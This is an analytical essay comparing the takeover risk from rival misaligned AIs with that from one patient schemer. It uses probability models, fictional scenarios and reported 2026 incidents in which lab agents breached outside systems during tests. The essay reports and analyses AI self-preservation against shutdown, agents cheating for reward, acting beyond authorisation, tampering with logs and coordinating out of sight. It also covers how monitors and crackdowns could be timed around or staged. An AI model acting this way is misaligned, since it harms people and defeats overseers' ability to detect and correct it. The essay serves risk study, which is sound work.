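The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, illustrates two ways to hold such an alliance together. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI that expects its developer to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese AI, receives the copy and decides to cooperate. The two AIs combine hundreds of thousands of instances into one organisation in which each depends on the other. Either would gain by betraying the other once it could seize power alone, but neither reaches that point.

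Later, with a trustworthy American AI about to overtake them, the two estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. They threaten a war that would kill many people and bargain for three quarters of space, with half going to Deep-1's successor and a quarter to Agent-4. The three AIs then design another AI to enforce the agreement. The story is an illustration and isn't evidence that real AIs would behave this way. The later bargain depends on a trustworthy AI, which the comparison between rivals and a lone schemer leaves out. The merger doesn't depend on one, and it shows how two rivals could become one schemer.

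An alliance of misaligned AIs would have to last only until humanity had lost, and a war among the winners afterwards would come too late to help people. But if the members expect that war, each has a reason to turn on the others just before the final attack, and fear of this could break up the alliance much earlier. Mutual dependence of the kind in the scenario reduces this risk to the alliance by making early betrayal useless.

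While misaligned AIs are allied, they no longer need to attack early for fear of one another, and they can compare estimates before any of them acts. A lasting alliance therefore acts like a single patient schemer with more computing power and access to several companies.

An alliance's additional resources could make it more dangerous than a lone schemer. In the earlier table, a lone schemer with a 2 percent monthly risk of losing its opportunity had a 54 percent overall chance of takeover. If sharing knowledge made the alliance's odds of success grow by 30 percent a month instead of 20, and its monthly risk stayed at 2 percent, it would attack after about 19 months with a 93 percent chance of success. Including the risk of losing its opportunity before then, its overall chance of takeover would be 64 percent.

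Having several members also changes the risk an alliance takes by waiting. Suppose two allies each face an independent 2 percent risk of removal every month, and either could carry out their joint plan alone. If they wait 26 months for a 90 percent chance of success, as the lone schemer did, at least one has an 84 percent chance of lasting that long, and the chance of takeover is 75 percent. If losing one member always meant losing the other, the chance that both last would be only 35 percent, and the chance of takeover would fall to 32 percent. Routine retraining might remove one member without exposing its partner, but an investigation that uncovered one schemer could find its messages to the other. An alliance of two is therefore worse for people than a lone schemer if its members can be lost separately, and may be better if catching one leads investigators to both.

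## What a failed takeover attempt changes

The argument from early failure holds only if people learn from a failed attack and make the next one less likely to succeed. They have to notice the attempt and recognise it as the work of a misaligned AI, when it could look like an ordinary hack or a software fault. Their response then has to be strong enough to hinder the AIs that are still hidden as well as the one that failed.

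Even if each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, all four happen only 24 percent of the time. With three failed attacks, the chance that at least one leads people through all four steps rises to 56 percent, which gives the hopeful side a reason to want more failures. But the 56 percent figure holds only if the failures are independent, and people who ignored the first attack because experts disagreed about what it meant may ignore the second for the same reason.

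### Lessons from earlier disasters

titotal expects a strong reaction. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and airline passengers spent the next twenty years taking off their shoes at security checks. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. If an AI deliberately killed people, titotal argues, the urge to clamp down would be enormous. The company might insist that it was only a glitch, but the public probably wouldn't care about the difference.

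Both examples also show that a strong response can be too narrow. The shoe checks were a response to a failed bombing in December 2001, when a passenger hid explosives in his shoes, and they guard only against that method. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that compared several past disasters. The treaties cover early notification and emergency assistance, so they do more to help countries cope with the next accident than to prevent it.

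That speed depended on earlier preparation. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had the necessary experts, and included the Soviet Union. It also helped that the cause was clear and the fallout had crossed borders. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, very little radiation escaped and no treaty followed. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. Still, a small warning can help later. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl.

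The sceptics' main example is the pandemic. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recalls urging people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. One aim was a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In his view the campaigners achieved almost nothing, even though few people have a stake in that research, whereas the economic pressure to build AI is enormous. If tens of millions of deaths couldn't bring about the easier ban, Soares argues, a warning shot won't bring about the harder one on AI.

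Several readers disagreed. One cited the Y2K bug, the American programme to secure Soviet weapons, and the tracking of asteroids as cases where governments took a threat seriously. A British reader had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Another suggested that AI companies might slow down after a warning shot even if governments did nothing, which is close to what happened in 2026. The pandemic is also an imperfect comparison because, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes, its origin remains unresolved. People who disagreed about whether research had caused it were unlikely to agree to ban that research.

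Some doubt that a useful failure will happen at all. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* argues that very few AIs would be strong enough to frighten people but weak enough to fail, and that an AI in this narrow range would probably realise it and wait. Rivalry doesn't widen the range, but it makes waiting less likely, since an AI that expects a competitor to win first may attack anyway. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a clear disaster would almost certainly come from an AI much less capable than the ones to fear. People might defeat it and conclude that they could defeat more capable ones too.

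Frequent failures could also make each one less shocking. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning works best when it is sudden and unexpected, because people get used to harm that grows slowly. The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, worries that this is already happening, and objects to papers that seem to treat lying or cheating about 1 percent of the time as a pretty good result. These concerns needn't conflict with titotal's view that ever stronger attacks would be hard to ignore. If rivals cause a minor incident every month for years, people may well stop paying attention, but two or three large attacks within a year would be much harder to get used to.

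### How long it took to notice

The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of this. None was a takeover attempt, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents seem to have stayed focused on their assigned tests and had no independent goals. But the agents did things their developers hadn't intended and wouldn't have accepted, so the incidents show how quickly people notice such behaviour and how they respond.

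OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident ten weeks after the first sign of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives May 12 as the date when one agent first left a note for others, and an internal team saw similar activity in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the agents' traffic brought down the server that hosted the board. The security team blocked a known route of attack and rebuilt the server, and the rebuild unintentionally erased the messages. By July 8 the agents had a new board, and within four days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

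Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to itself on July 20. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found that its models had also caused incidents, the earliest in April. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

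These agents made little effort to hide from people, yet people still took weeks or months to notice what they had done. An AI that did hide would presumably go undetected for longer. But after one attack became public, another company found its own incidents within days, so a single visible failure can expose others that nobody was looking for.

### Security fault or misalignment

In June and early July, OpenAI's staff saw what the agents were doing but treated it as a security problem. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or grasp why communication between agents mattered. They closed the route they knew about, and the agents found others. By late August the company instead blamed four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It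 then began to change how it trains its models, which it had no reason to do while it thought the problem was a faulty server.

According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the four incidents the transcript search found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. People who want to blame only human error can point to that configuration error.

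California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The lawsuit can make companies more careful whether or not anyone agrees that the agents were misaligned, which fits titotal's point that the public may not care whether they were. But the diagnosis affects the remedy. A court that blames poor containment will probably order better containment, which would pose little threat to a patient schemer that is behaving well.

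Officials can also get basic facts wrong. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement about 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, describes the company as having "released" an experimental model in July. But the model that drove the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

Gwern, who writes about AI, calls the idea of a warning shot circular, because people say they'll take a risk seriously after a warning shot but count an event as one only if it convinces them. A failed takeover attempt would be harder to explain away than an AI cheating on a test, though a determined sceptic could still blame a bug or a foreign government.

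One remedy is to decide in advance what would count as a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes several wasted warnings to experts' disagreement at the time about what was happening. Its author took the arrival of talking computers as a warning, but only after years of thinking about what such an event would mean. Developers and governments could similarly agree beforehand on which observations would make them stop a training run.

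### What companies and governments did

The companies made the most concrete changes. By August 26, OpenAI had quarantined the weights of the model that drove the attack, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training runs and evaluations where a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity when they receive the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

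*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic built that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, although Fortune (2026) dates the start of that move to April, three months before the company's review. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further unwanted actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

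There is some evidence that such changes lower risk. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. However, OpenAI refined its monitors with hindsight from the incident, so they may do worse against a new kind of attack. Other parts of its plan, including fully automatic shutdown in severe cases, are still goals.

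The companies slowed down only briefly. OpenAI was still delaying its Astra model in late August but had released it by late October. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that both companies had paused or slowed some of their work, but that "neither is stopping". Competitors were close behind, so a company that stopped alone would soon lose its lead, and the other companies' models would keep improving.

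On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for a way around this problem. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* emphasises that they asked for the option to slow down, not for an immediate pause. Mowshowitz writes that until the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because the tools for doing so were poor. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed laws that would let the government block risky training. These proposals won't reduce the risk until someone builds the tools or passes the laws.

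Governments have mostly asked questions so far. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the European Commission's AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6, but it could open formal investigations within weeks and eventually impose fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). California's lawsuit, which also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, is only a few weeks old.

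By then, nearly five months had passed since the attack, about as long as governments took to agree on the Chernobyl treaties. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across Europe while the Hugging Face attack killed no one. A takeover attempt that did kill people would surely bring a stronger response. The 2026 record is more useful as evidence of who acts first, since companies changed their practices within weeks while governments took months to decide whether their existing powers applied.

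### Whether the response reaches hidden AIs

Quarantining a model hinders only that model, while monitoring every training run also affects AIs that have never done anything suspicious. But in the rivalry case, the hidden AIs are likely to be at other companies, where one developer's reforms have no effect unless the others copy them. Events in the summer of 2026 give some reason to hope they will. Anthropic started its review almost immediately after OpenAI's disclosure, and Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. If OpenAI had fixed its problem in secret, the other companies might not have looked for similar problems.

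People also learn more from a failure if the hidden AIs resemble the one that failed. Investigators can look for the same warning signs in AIs trained by similar methods, but less of what they learn will carry over to AIs that have different origins and plan to attack in different ways. This complicates the hopeful argument, because AIs that are very alike may also find it easier to cooperate, and might not make the early attempt at all.

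The wrong response to a failed takeover attempt could leave people knowing less about misalignment. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, regrets that OpenAI has shelved the model behind the attack. She thinks researchers should experiment on it under tighter security, since it is rare evidence of how misalignment arises. She also opposes giving up cybersecurity evaluations, because dangerous abilities would still exist without anyone having measured them. Some people in Washington have suggested to her that developers punish the model. She considers this very dangerous, because penalties for failing impossible tasks were a large part of why the agents were so desperate to cheat.

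### Whether clear warnings will continue

Cotra says the Hugging Face incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. The agents were capable enough to do alarming things but seemed uninterested in hiding them from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they attacked an outside company that was not important to their aims. If they had taken human investigators into account, they might have stayed inside OpenAI's network, and the public might never have heard of them.

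Future agents will probably pay more attention to people, for instance because companies start using human judgement to grade their work. Cotra imagines agents that secretly run copies of themselves inside a company, take some of its computing power and corrupt the training data of later models. Outsiders would see none of this, and the company might not either if the agents had tampered with its logs. The Hugging Face agents had already begun to learn how to tamper with logs. At least 96 of the transcripts investigators examined contained commands that differed from the ones the agents had run.

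Investigators could still follow events because the agents wrote their reasoning in English and left it unaltered. If later models reason in a form people can't read, investigators may have to ask another AI what happened, with no way to check the answer. Even in 2026, investigators saw only part of the record. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13. That period excluded the July 19 breach of OpenAI's own systems.

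Cotra's argument is a serious problem for the hopeful view, which depends on failed takeover attempts being visible. Rivalry may help a little, because an AI that fears a competitor has less time to learn to hide. It would also eventually have to do something people would notice to take over the world, but its attempt might fail long before that. If a rival AI were caught trying to seize its own company's data centre, outsiders would find out only if the company told them, and the company could expect lawsuits if it did.

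### Attacks triggered by exposure

A hidden AI that sees another one fail may decide to attack before people come looking for it. titotal illustrates this with a story in which an AI assigned to build a car factory secretly builds a biological laboratory in the basement and kills several people to cover it up. When the news breaks, several dozen other AIs that had seemed well behaved go rogue at once. They all fail, but dozens of people die.

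The waiting rule suggests how likely this is. If a crackdown raised the monthly risk of losing the opportunity from 2 percent to 10 percent for AIs like the lone schemer in the earlier table, they would attack once their chance of success reached 50 percent instead of 90 percent. The crackdown's effect on a particular AI depends on how ready it already is.

| Chance of success when the crackdown begins | Months it waits, without and with the crackdown | Overall chance of takeover without the crackdown | Overall chance of takeover with it |
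|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18, then 7 | 63% | 25% |
| 40% | 13, then 2 | 69% | 41% |
| 60% | 9, then 0 | 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 4, then 0 | 83% | 80% |

The last two AIs attack immediately, and people would probably blame the crackdown. Yet each AI is less likely to win than it was before, because it is attacking earlier than it had planned, and it had planned for the time that suited it best. The crackdown helps most against AIs that are far from ready and hardly at all against one that is nearly ready.

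There are two important exceptions. The first is that a crackdown may provoke AIs that might never have attacked if people had left them alone. In the version of Saklakov's model in which attacks can fail, an AI that faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step attacks only if its chance of success is at least about 51 percent. If a crackdown raises the risk to 5 percent per step, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. An AI with a 30 percent chance of success would have kept working before the crackdown but would attack after it. The second exception is that several AIs may attack on the same day. The attacks might overwhelm people who could have stopped them one at a time, and more people would die even if every attack failed.

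Developers could reduce this danger by tightening their controls first and announcing them afterwards, because an AI that learns of an inspection planned for next month has a strong reason to act before it. But secrecy would keep other developers from searching their own systems, as Anthropic searched its own in July. Warning the other companies privately and publishing a few days later might avoid the worst of both problems, though an AI that handles a company's internal messages could still learn of the warning.

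### Staging a rival's failure

A hidden AI might also fake a rival's failed takeover attempt in order to slow its competitors. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that people only have to believe that AI caused an event for it to have an effect. Similarly, blaming a particular AI can have an effect even if that AI wasn't responsible.

An AI has more reason to stage a failure when it has few rivals, and less when people respond to every incident by checking all their models. Suppose four hidden AIs each have a 25 percent chance of ending up in control. If one of them gets a rival removed this way, its chance rises to 33 percent, unless people discover what it did or catch it in a general crackdown. It gains from the trick only if the chance of being caught in either way is below 25 percent. With twenty AIs, the limit is 5 percent, because removing one of nineteen rivals helps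 little. With only two, it is 50 percent.

No AI is known to have tried this. Forging another AI's records would be difficult, and the Hugging Face agents altered only their own. But a schemer may not need to forge anything if it can persuade a rival to carry out a real attack. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised the potential for real harm. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Investigators who looked only at the agent that ran the code would miss the one that encouraged it.

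## The combined risk and damage of many attempts

Even when people learn from failed attempts, each new attempt gives an AI another chance to win, and a single win is enough. The total risk depends on how many AIs attack, how good their plans are, how much people learn between attempts, and whether the attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

### How the risk adds up

The twenty AIs whose fear of one another pushed them to attack each had only a 20 percent chance of success. People keep control only if every attempt fails. If all twenty try, the attempts are independent, and nobody learns from them, the chance of that is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 percent.

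Learning lowers the risk from later attempts. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the learning factor is *r*, the second succeeds with probability *pr*, the third with *pr*², and so on. The total chance of takeover after *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *pr*)(1 − *pr*²) … (1 − *pr*^(*n*−1)).

The table gives this total when the first attempt has a 20 percent chance.

| Number of attempts | Learning factor 1 | Learning factor 0.9 | Learning factor 0.7 | Learning factor 0.5 |
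|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 38% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 45% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 85% | 51% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 88% | 51% | 35% |

With a learning factor of 0.5, nearly all of the risk comes from the first three attempts. The next seventeen add only about 3 percentage points, so fifty rivals are hardly more dangerous than five. With a factor of 0.9, going from three attempts to twenty nearly doubles the risk.

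The combined risk also depends on how likely the early attempts are to succeed. If the first had only a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds would be 64 percent without learning, and 36 percent if learning cut each attempt's chance to 0.9 times that of the one before. Very overconfident attackers are therefore much less dangerous as a group than rivals that attack early for good reasons.

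### Compared with one patient schemer

Suppose a lone schemer has a 50 percent chance of staying hidden until it is ready, and a 99 percent chance of succeeding if it does. Its chance of takeover is 0.50 × 0.99, or about 50 percent. The twenty rivals are safer than this schemer if the learning factor is 0.5, and much more dangerous if it is 0.9. The next table shows the point at which the rivals become more dangerous.

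| Lone schemer's chance of staying hidden | Its total chance of takeover | Twenty rivals are safer if the learning factor is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 0.92 |
| 70% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 20% | never |

In the last row, the rivals' first attempt alone is as dangerous as the schemer, so no amount of learning afterwards can make the rivals less dangerous than the schemer. If the schemer will almost certainly stay hidden, even modest learning makes the rivals the lesser danger. These inputs are all illustrative. Nobody has measured a learning factor for takeover attempts, and it would be hard to derive one from the companies' reforms after the 2026 incidents.

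Fewer rivals don't necessarily mean less risk. Three attempts with a 20 percent chance each have a 49 percent chance of at least one success, even if nobody learns from the failures. That is about the same as the lone schemer's chance in the middle row. But three AIs have little reason to attack with such poor plans. If they waited until the first attempt had a 50 percent chance, the combined chance would be 88 percent without learning and 67 percent with a learning factor of 0.5.

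The formula also assumes that all twenty AIs attack early, but once nineteen have failed, the last has no rivals left and can wait like a lone schemer. With a learning factor of 0.5, people survive the first nineteen attempts in 65 percent of cases. If the last AI then had a lone schemer's 50 percent chance, the combined risk would rise from 35 percent to 67 percent. Rivalry would remain safer only if the earlier failures cut the last AI's chance of staying hidden below about 23 percent.

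A similar problem arises when people catch a lone schemer, because its developer will probably build another model. If each replacement were also a schemer with a 50 percent chance of staying hidden, the chance that at least one schemer stayed hidden would reach 74 percent after two generations and 87 percent after three. So a lone schemer can also be the first of many attempts, unless people learn from catching it how to avoid building the next one.

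### Attempts that succeed or fail together

A 20 percent chance of success can mean two things. Each attempt might depend on its own luck, such as whether a particular guard notices a particular intrusion. Or one possible world in five might be easy to take over, so that any competent attempt succeeds there and none succeeds anywhere else. In the second case, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is still 20 percent, even if people learn nothing from the failures.

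Reality is probably somewhere in between. The next table assumes that each possible world has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability) with an average of 20 percent. A higher correlation means that whether an attempt succeeds depends more on which world it takes place in. The examples also assume that neither the AIs nor humans learn from earlier attempts.

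| Correlation between outcomes | Three attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

If the twenty AIs' attempts share all their causes instead of being independent, the total risk falls as much as it would if nineteen of the AIs were removed. Counting the rivals but ignoring what their attempts have in common could therefore put an estimate off by a factor of five. At a correlation of 0.5, the rivals are about as dangerous as the lone schemer with a 50 percent chance of staying hidden, even without any learning.

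Shared causes can also make it look as if people are learning from failed attempts. At a correlation of 0.5, the second attempt has only a 10 percent chance of success if the first has failed, and the third has about a 7 percent chance if the first two have failed. The chances fall even though people's defences haven't improved, because each failure is evidence that their world was hard to take over from the start. After several failures, people might credit their new safety rules and trust those rules against an AI with a much better plan.

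Whether the causes are shared depends partly on technology. The AI Futures Project calls a field such as biology or computer security "offense-dominant" if causing harm there is easier than preventing it. If biology is offense-dominant, every AI that can design a pathogen benefits. Access to laboratories and the quality of company monitoring vary more independently from one AI to another.

The combined risk also depends on whether the AIs try the same method. Suppose there are ten possible methods of takeover, two of them work, and no AI knows which. If twenty AIs all choose the same method, the chance that any of them succeeds is 20 percent. If nine of them each choose a different method, at least one is certain to succeed. So although variety among rivals makes an alliance between them less likely, it also makes it more likely that one of them finds a weakness. Different companies' models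 make strongly similar forecasting errors, which suggests that their plans might overlap too, though forecasting is only a small part of planning a takeover.

A world that is hard to take over today may also become easier to take over as AIs improve. Suppose the attempts are spread over ten years, and the share of worlds in which a competent attempt would succeed rises from 20 percent to 60 percent. Even if the causes of success are fully shared across attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 percent, provided some AI is still trying at the end. A patient schemer is waiting for this change, and the 99 percent figure is based on the assumption that it eventually comes.

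### Deaths from attempts that fail

Failed attempts can kill people without changing who is in control. We can compare those deaths with the toll of a successful takeover, which Redwood Research very roughly estimates would kill half of humanity. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99, with similar uncertainty.

If the lone schemer has a 50 percent chance of staying hidden, it kills about 25 percent of humanity in expectation. Twenty rivals with a learning factor of 0.5 kill about 17 percent through successful takeovers, plus anyone killed in failed attempts. On average about 13 of their attempts fail, since the series ends early if one succeeds. In a world of 8.3 billion people, the rivals would be as deadly as the lone schemer if each failure killed about 45 million people, which is more than most estimates of the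 Covid-19 pandemic's death toll.

Redwood Research thinks people's decisions probably shouldn't depend much on whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 percent of humanity or 90 percent. In this example, the break-even figure would be about 23 million deaths per failed attempt at 25 percent and about 82 million at 90 percent, so the main conclusion is the same.

The number of people a successful takeover kills matters more. Rivals that win while they are still weak may have to kill more people to do it. If an early winner kills 60 percent of humanity and a patient schemer kills 45 percent, the break-even figure falls to about 8 million deaths per failed attempt. If the learning factor is 0.69, the two situations are equally likely to end in takeover, and any deaths from failed attempts make rivalry worse on this measure.

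GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the harm from much smaller biological attacks, though by human terrorists. If AI let many more science graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and plan how to use them, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, roughly a thirtieth of the 45 million above. An AI that wanted to end human control would presumably aim for something far deadlier than a lone terrorist could manage, so its failed attempts could also do far more damage.

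Each attack can also weaken people's defences against the next one. It might destroy power stations, fill the hospitals or kill some of the few people who know how to find a hidden AI. If this damage outweighs what people learn, the learning factor is above 1. With a factor of 1.1 and a 20 percent chance of success on the first attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 75 percent, compared with 67 percent if nothing changes between attempts. The factor is most likely to be above 1 when the attacks come close together, because rebuilding a power grid takes longer than planning another attack. A few years between attempts would give people time to repair the damage and act on what they had learned.

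### When the AIs fight each other

People can also die when a rival AI is the target. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that a leading AI might not only delete its competitors' models but also use a biological weapon to kill or disable the people working on them. Such a weapon might take only weeks or months to make, according to the essay. A contagious disease would probably spread beyond the targeted company.

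The fighting may also spread to states that don't know who attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times to examine how the United States should prepare for a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. Players acting as senior security advisers to the US president faced a massive cyberattack that the government struggled to trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents were responsible. In a real attack, a government might retaliate against another country during that first week.

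The misaligned AIs in the AI Futures Project's scenario start such conflicts on purpose. Much of their 10 percent chance of takeover depends on turning people against one another. They help criminal and terrorist groups and spread stories that make other countries fear an American AI monopoly. An Iranian drone swarm then hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. Governments reach a settlement and enforce it by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months, and some people fear a complete economic collapse. All of this happens without an open takeover attempt. AI Futures Project member Daniel Kokotajlo finds the peaceful ending a little too optimistic and thinks a world war was also possible.

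Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about conflict that nobody can win. AIs of similar strength might fight for decades, they write, with people as a "civilian casualty". If such a war killed 1 percent of the people alive each year, about twice the rate of the Second World War, it would take about 28 years to kill 25 percent of humanity, the expected toll from the lone schemer above. A short war could therefore kill far fewer people than a takeover, but a permanent one would eventually kill more.

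How long such wars would last depends partly on whether the sides can make peace. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that Fearon's two main obstacles to a deal, private information and promises that neither side can trust, would be especially serious between AIs and people, partly because people have trouble measuring what AIs can do. More AIs also mean more relationships that can break down, since the number of pairs rises from one with humanity and a single AI to ten with humanity and four AIs. Some pairs of AIs might get along better than AIs and people do, but peace would need most of the pairs to hold.

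### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* shows how damage from many weak AIs could build up. It branches off from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which one American company, OpenBrain, dominates AI development. In mid-2026, someone publishes an AI that can copy itself across cloud servers without human control. Some users release it carelessly, and others do so deliberately, giving it money and instructions. By November, about 100,000 copies are running.

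About 70 percent of the AI copies try to earn money, often illegally. Another 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare for states, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals, and 3 percent are destructive. The destructive copies attack power grids, water treatment plants and ports. Most of these attacks fail, because the AIs are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. But they also attack poorly defended targets that human criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster relief, and poorer countries suffer most.

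In early 2027, the US government sends a much stronger model, Agent-2, to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Some copies rent cloud servers, and someone at a cloud provider notices and sells access to the model instead of reporting it. Within a month, Agent-2 has replaced most of the weaker rogue AIs, and by April there are about a million rogue AIs in total. People have learned from the earlier attacks, and governments have made cloud companies check their customers' identities, but the attackers have improved faster. Governments designed most of their obstacles for weaker models, and Agent-2 gets past most of them.

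Meanwhile, a terrorist group uses Agent-2 to develop a new pathogen, planning to hold millions of people to ransom. The group needs several months because laboratory work is slow and its equipment is old. Any resulting harm would count as collateral damage in the comparison, even though no AI is trying to take over.

Even a tiny risk from each copy matters when there are many copies. Suppose each of the 3,000 destructive copies in November had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26 percent. With a million rogue AIs and the same destructive share, it would be about 95 percent. But many of these copies run the same model and would make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance could be far lower.

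The scenario's ending is fairly hopeful. Constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the world settles into two balanced blocs whose superintelligent AIs are bound by a treaty. That supports the idea that many small failures can prepare people for a dangerous AI. But the crises change public opinion surprisingly little. In April 2027, 8 percent of Americans consider AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5 percent in the original *AI 2027*. The leak of Agent-2 also brings other companies within two months of OpenBrain, which gives OpenBrain more reason to release its models quickly.

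November 2026 has now passed, and the attack on Hugging Face in July involved about 1,200 agents from one company's tests, a far smaller problem than the one in the scenario. Most of the scenario's rogue AIs also don't seek control of the world, so they aren't rivals in the sense used here. The scenario is more useful for judging collateral damage than the chance of takeover.

### Whether several AIs are safer than one

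Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligent AIs to one, based on the example given earlier, in which each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. They accept that gambling on a single AI could be safer if wars between AIs were likely to last.

The example's result depends on how many friendly AIs people need. If there are twenty AIs and their values are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is friendly. The chance that at least four are is 13 percent, slightly better than the chance that a single AI would be friendly. But the chance of five or more is only 4 percent, so if people needed a quarter of the AIs to be friendly, they would be better off with one AI. In a very large population, close to a tenth would be friendly, and people's survival would depend on whether a tenth was enough.

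The AIs' values may not be independent either. If similar training made them all friendly or all hostile, twenty AIs would give people the same 10 percent chance as one.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives another reason for doubt. Competition may favour hostile AIs, because an AI that spends some of its resources on helping people has less left for growth. If friendly AIs started with a tenth of all resources and grew by 20 percent a year while the others grew by 22 percent, their share would fall to about 5 percent after 50 years. But the essay also points out that a world of many AIs gives developers repeated chances to learn. If the first AI has the wrong values, the second or third may have better ones and may soon replace it. This would reduce the number of hostile AIs, whereas the learning factor measures how well people resist the ones that exist.

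The 10 percent becomes zero when we compare rivals with a lone schemer, so the example is no reason to think that several hostile AIs are safer than one. People might still gain some influence by joining a coalition, but only while they control something the AIs need, such as power stations or chip factories.

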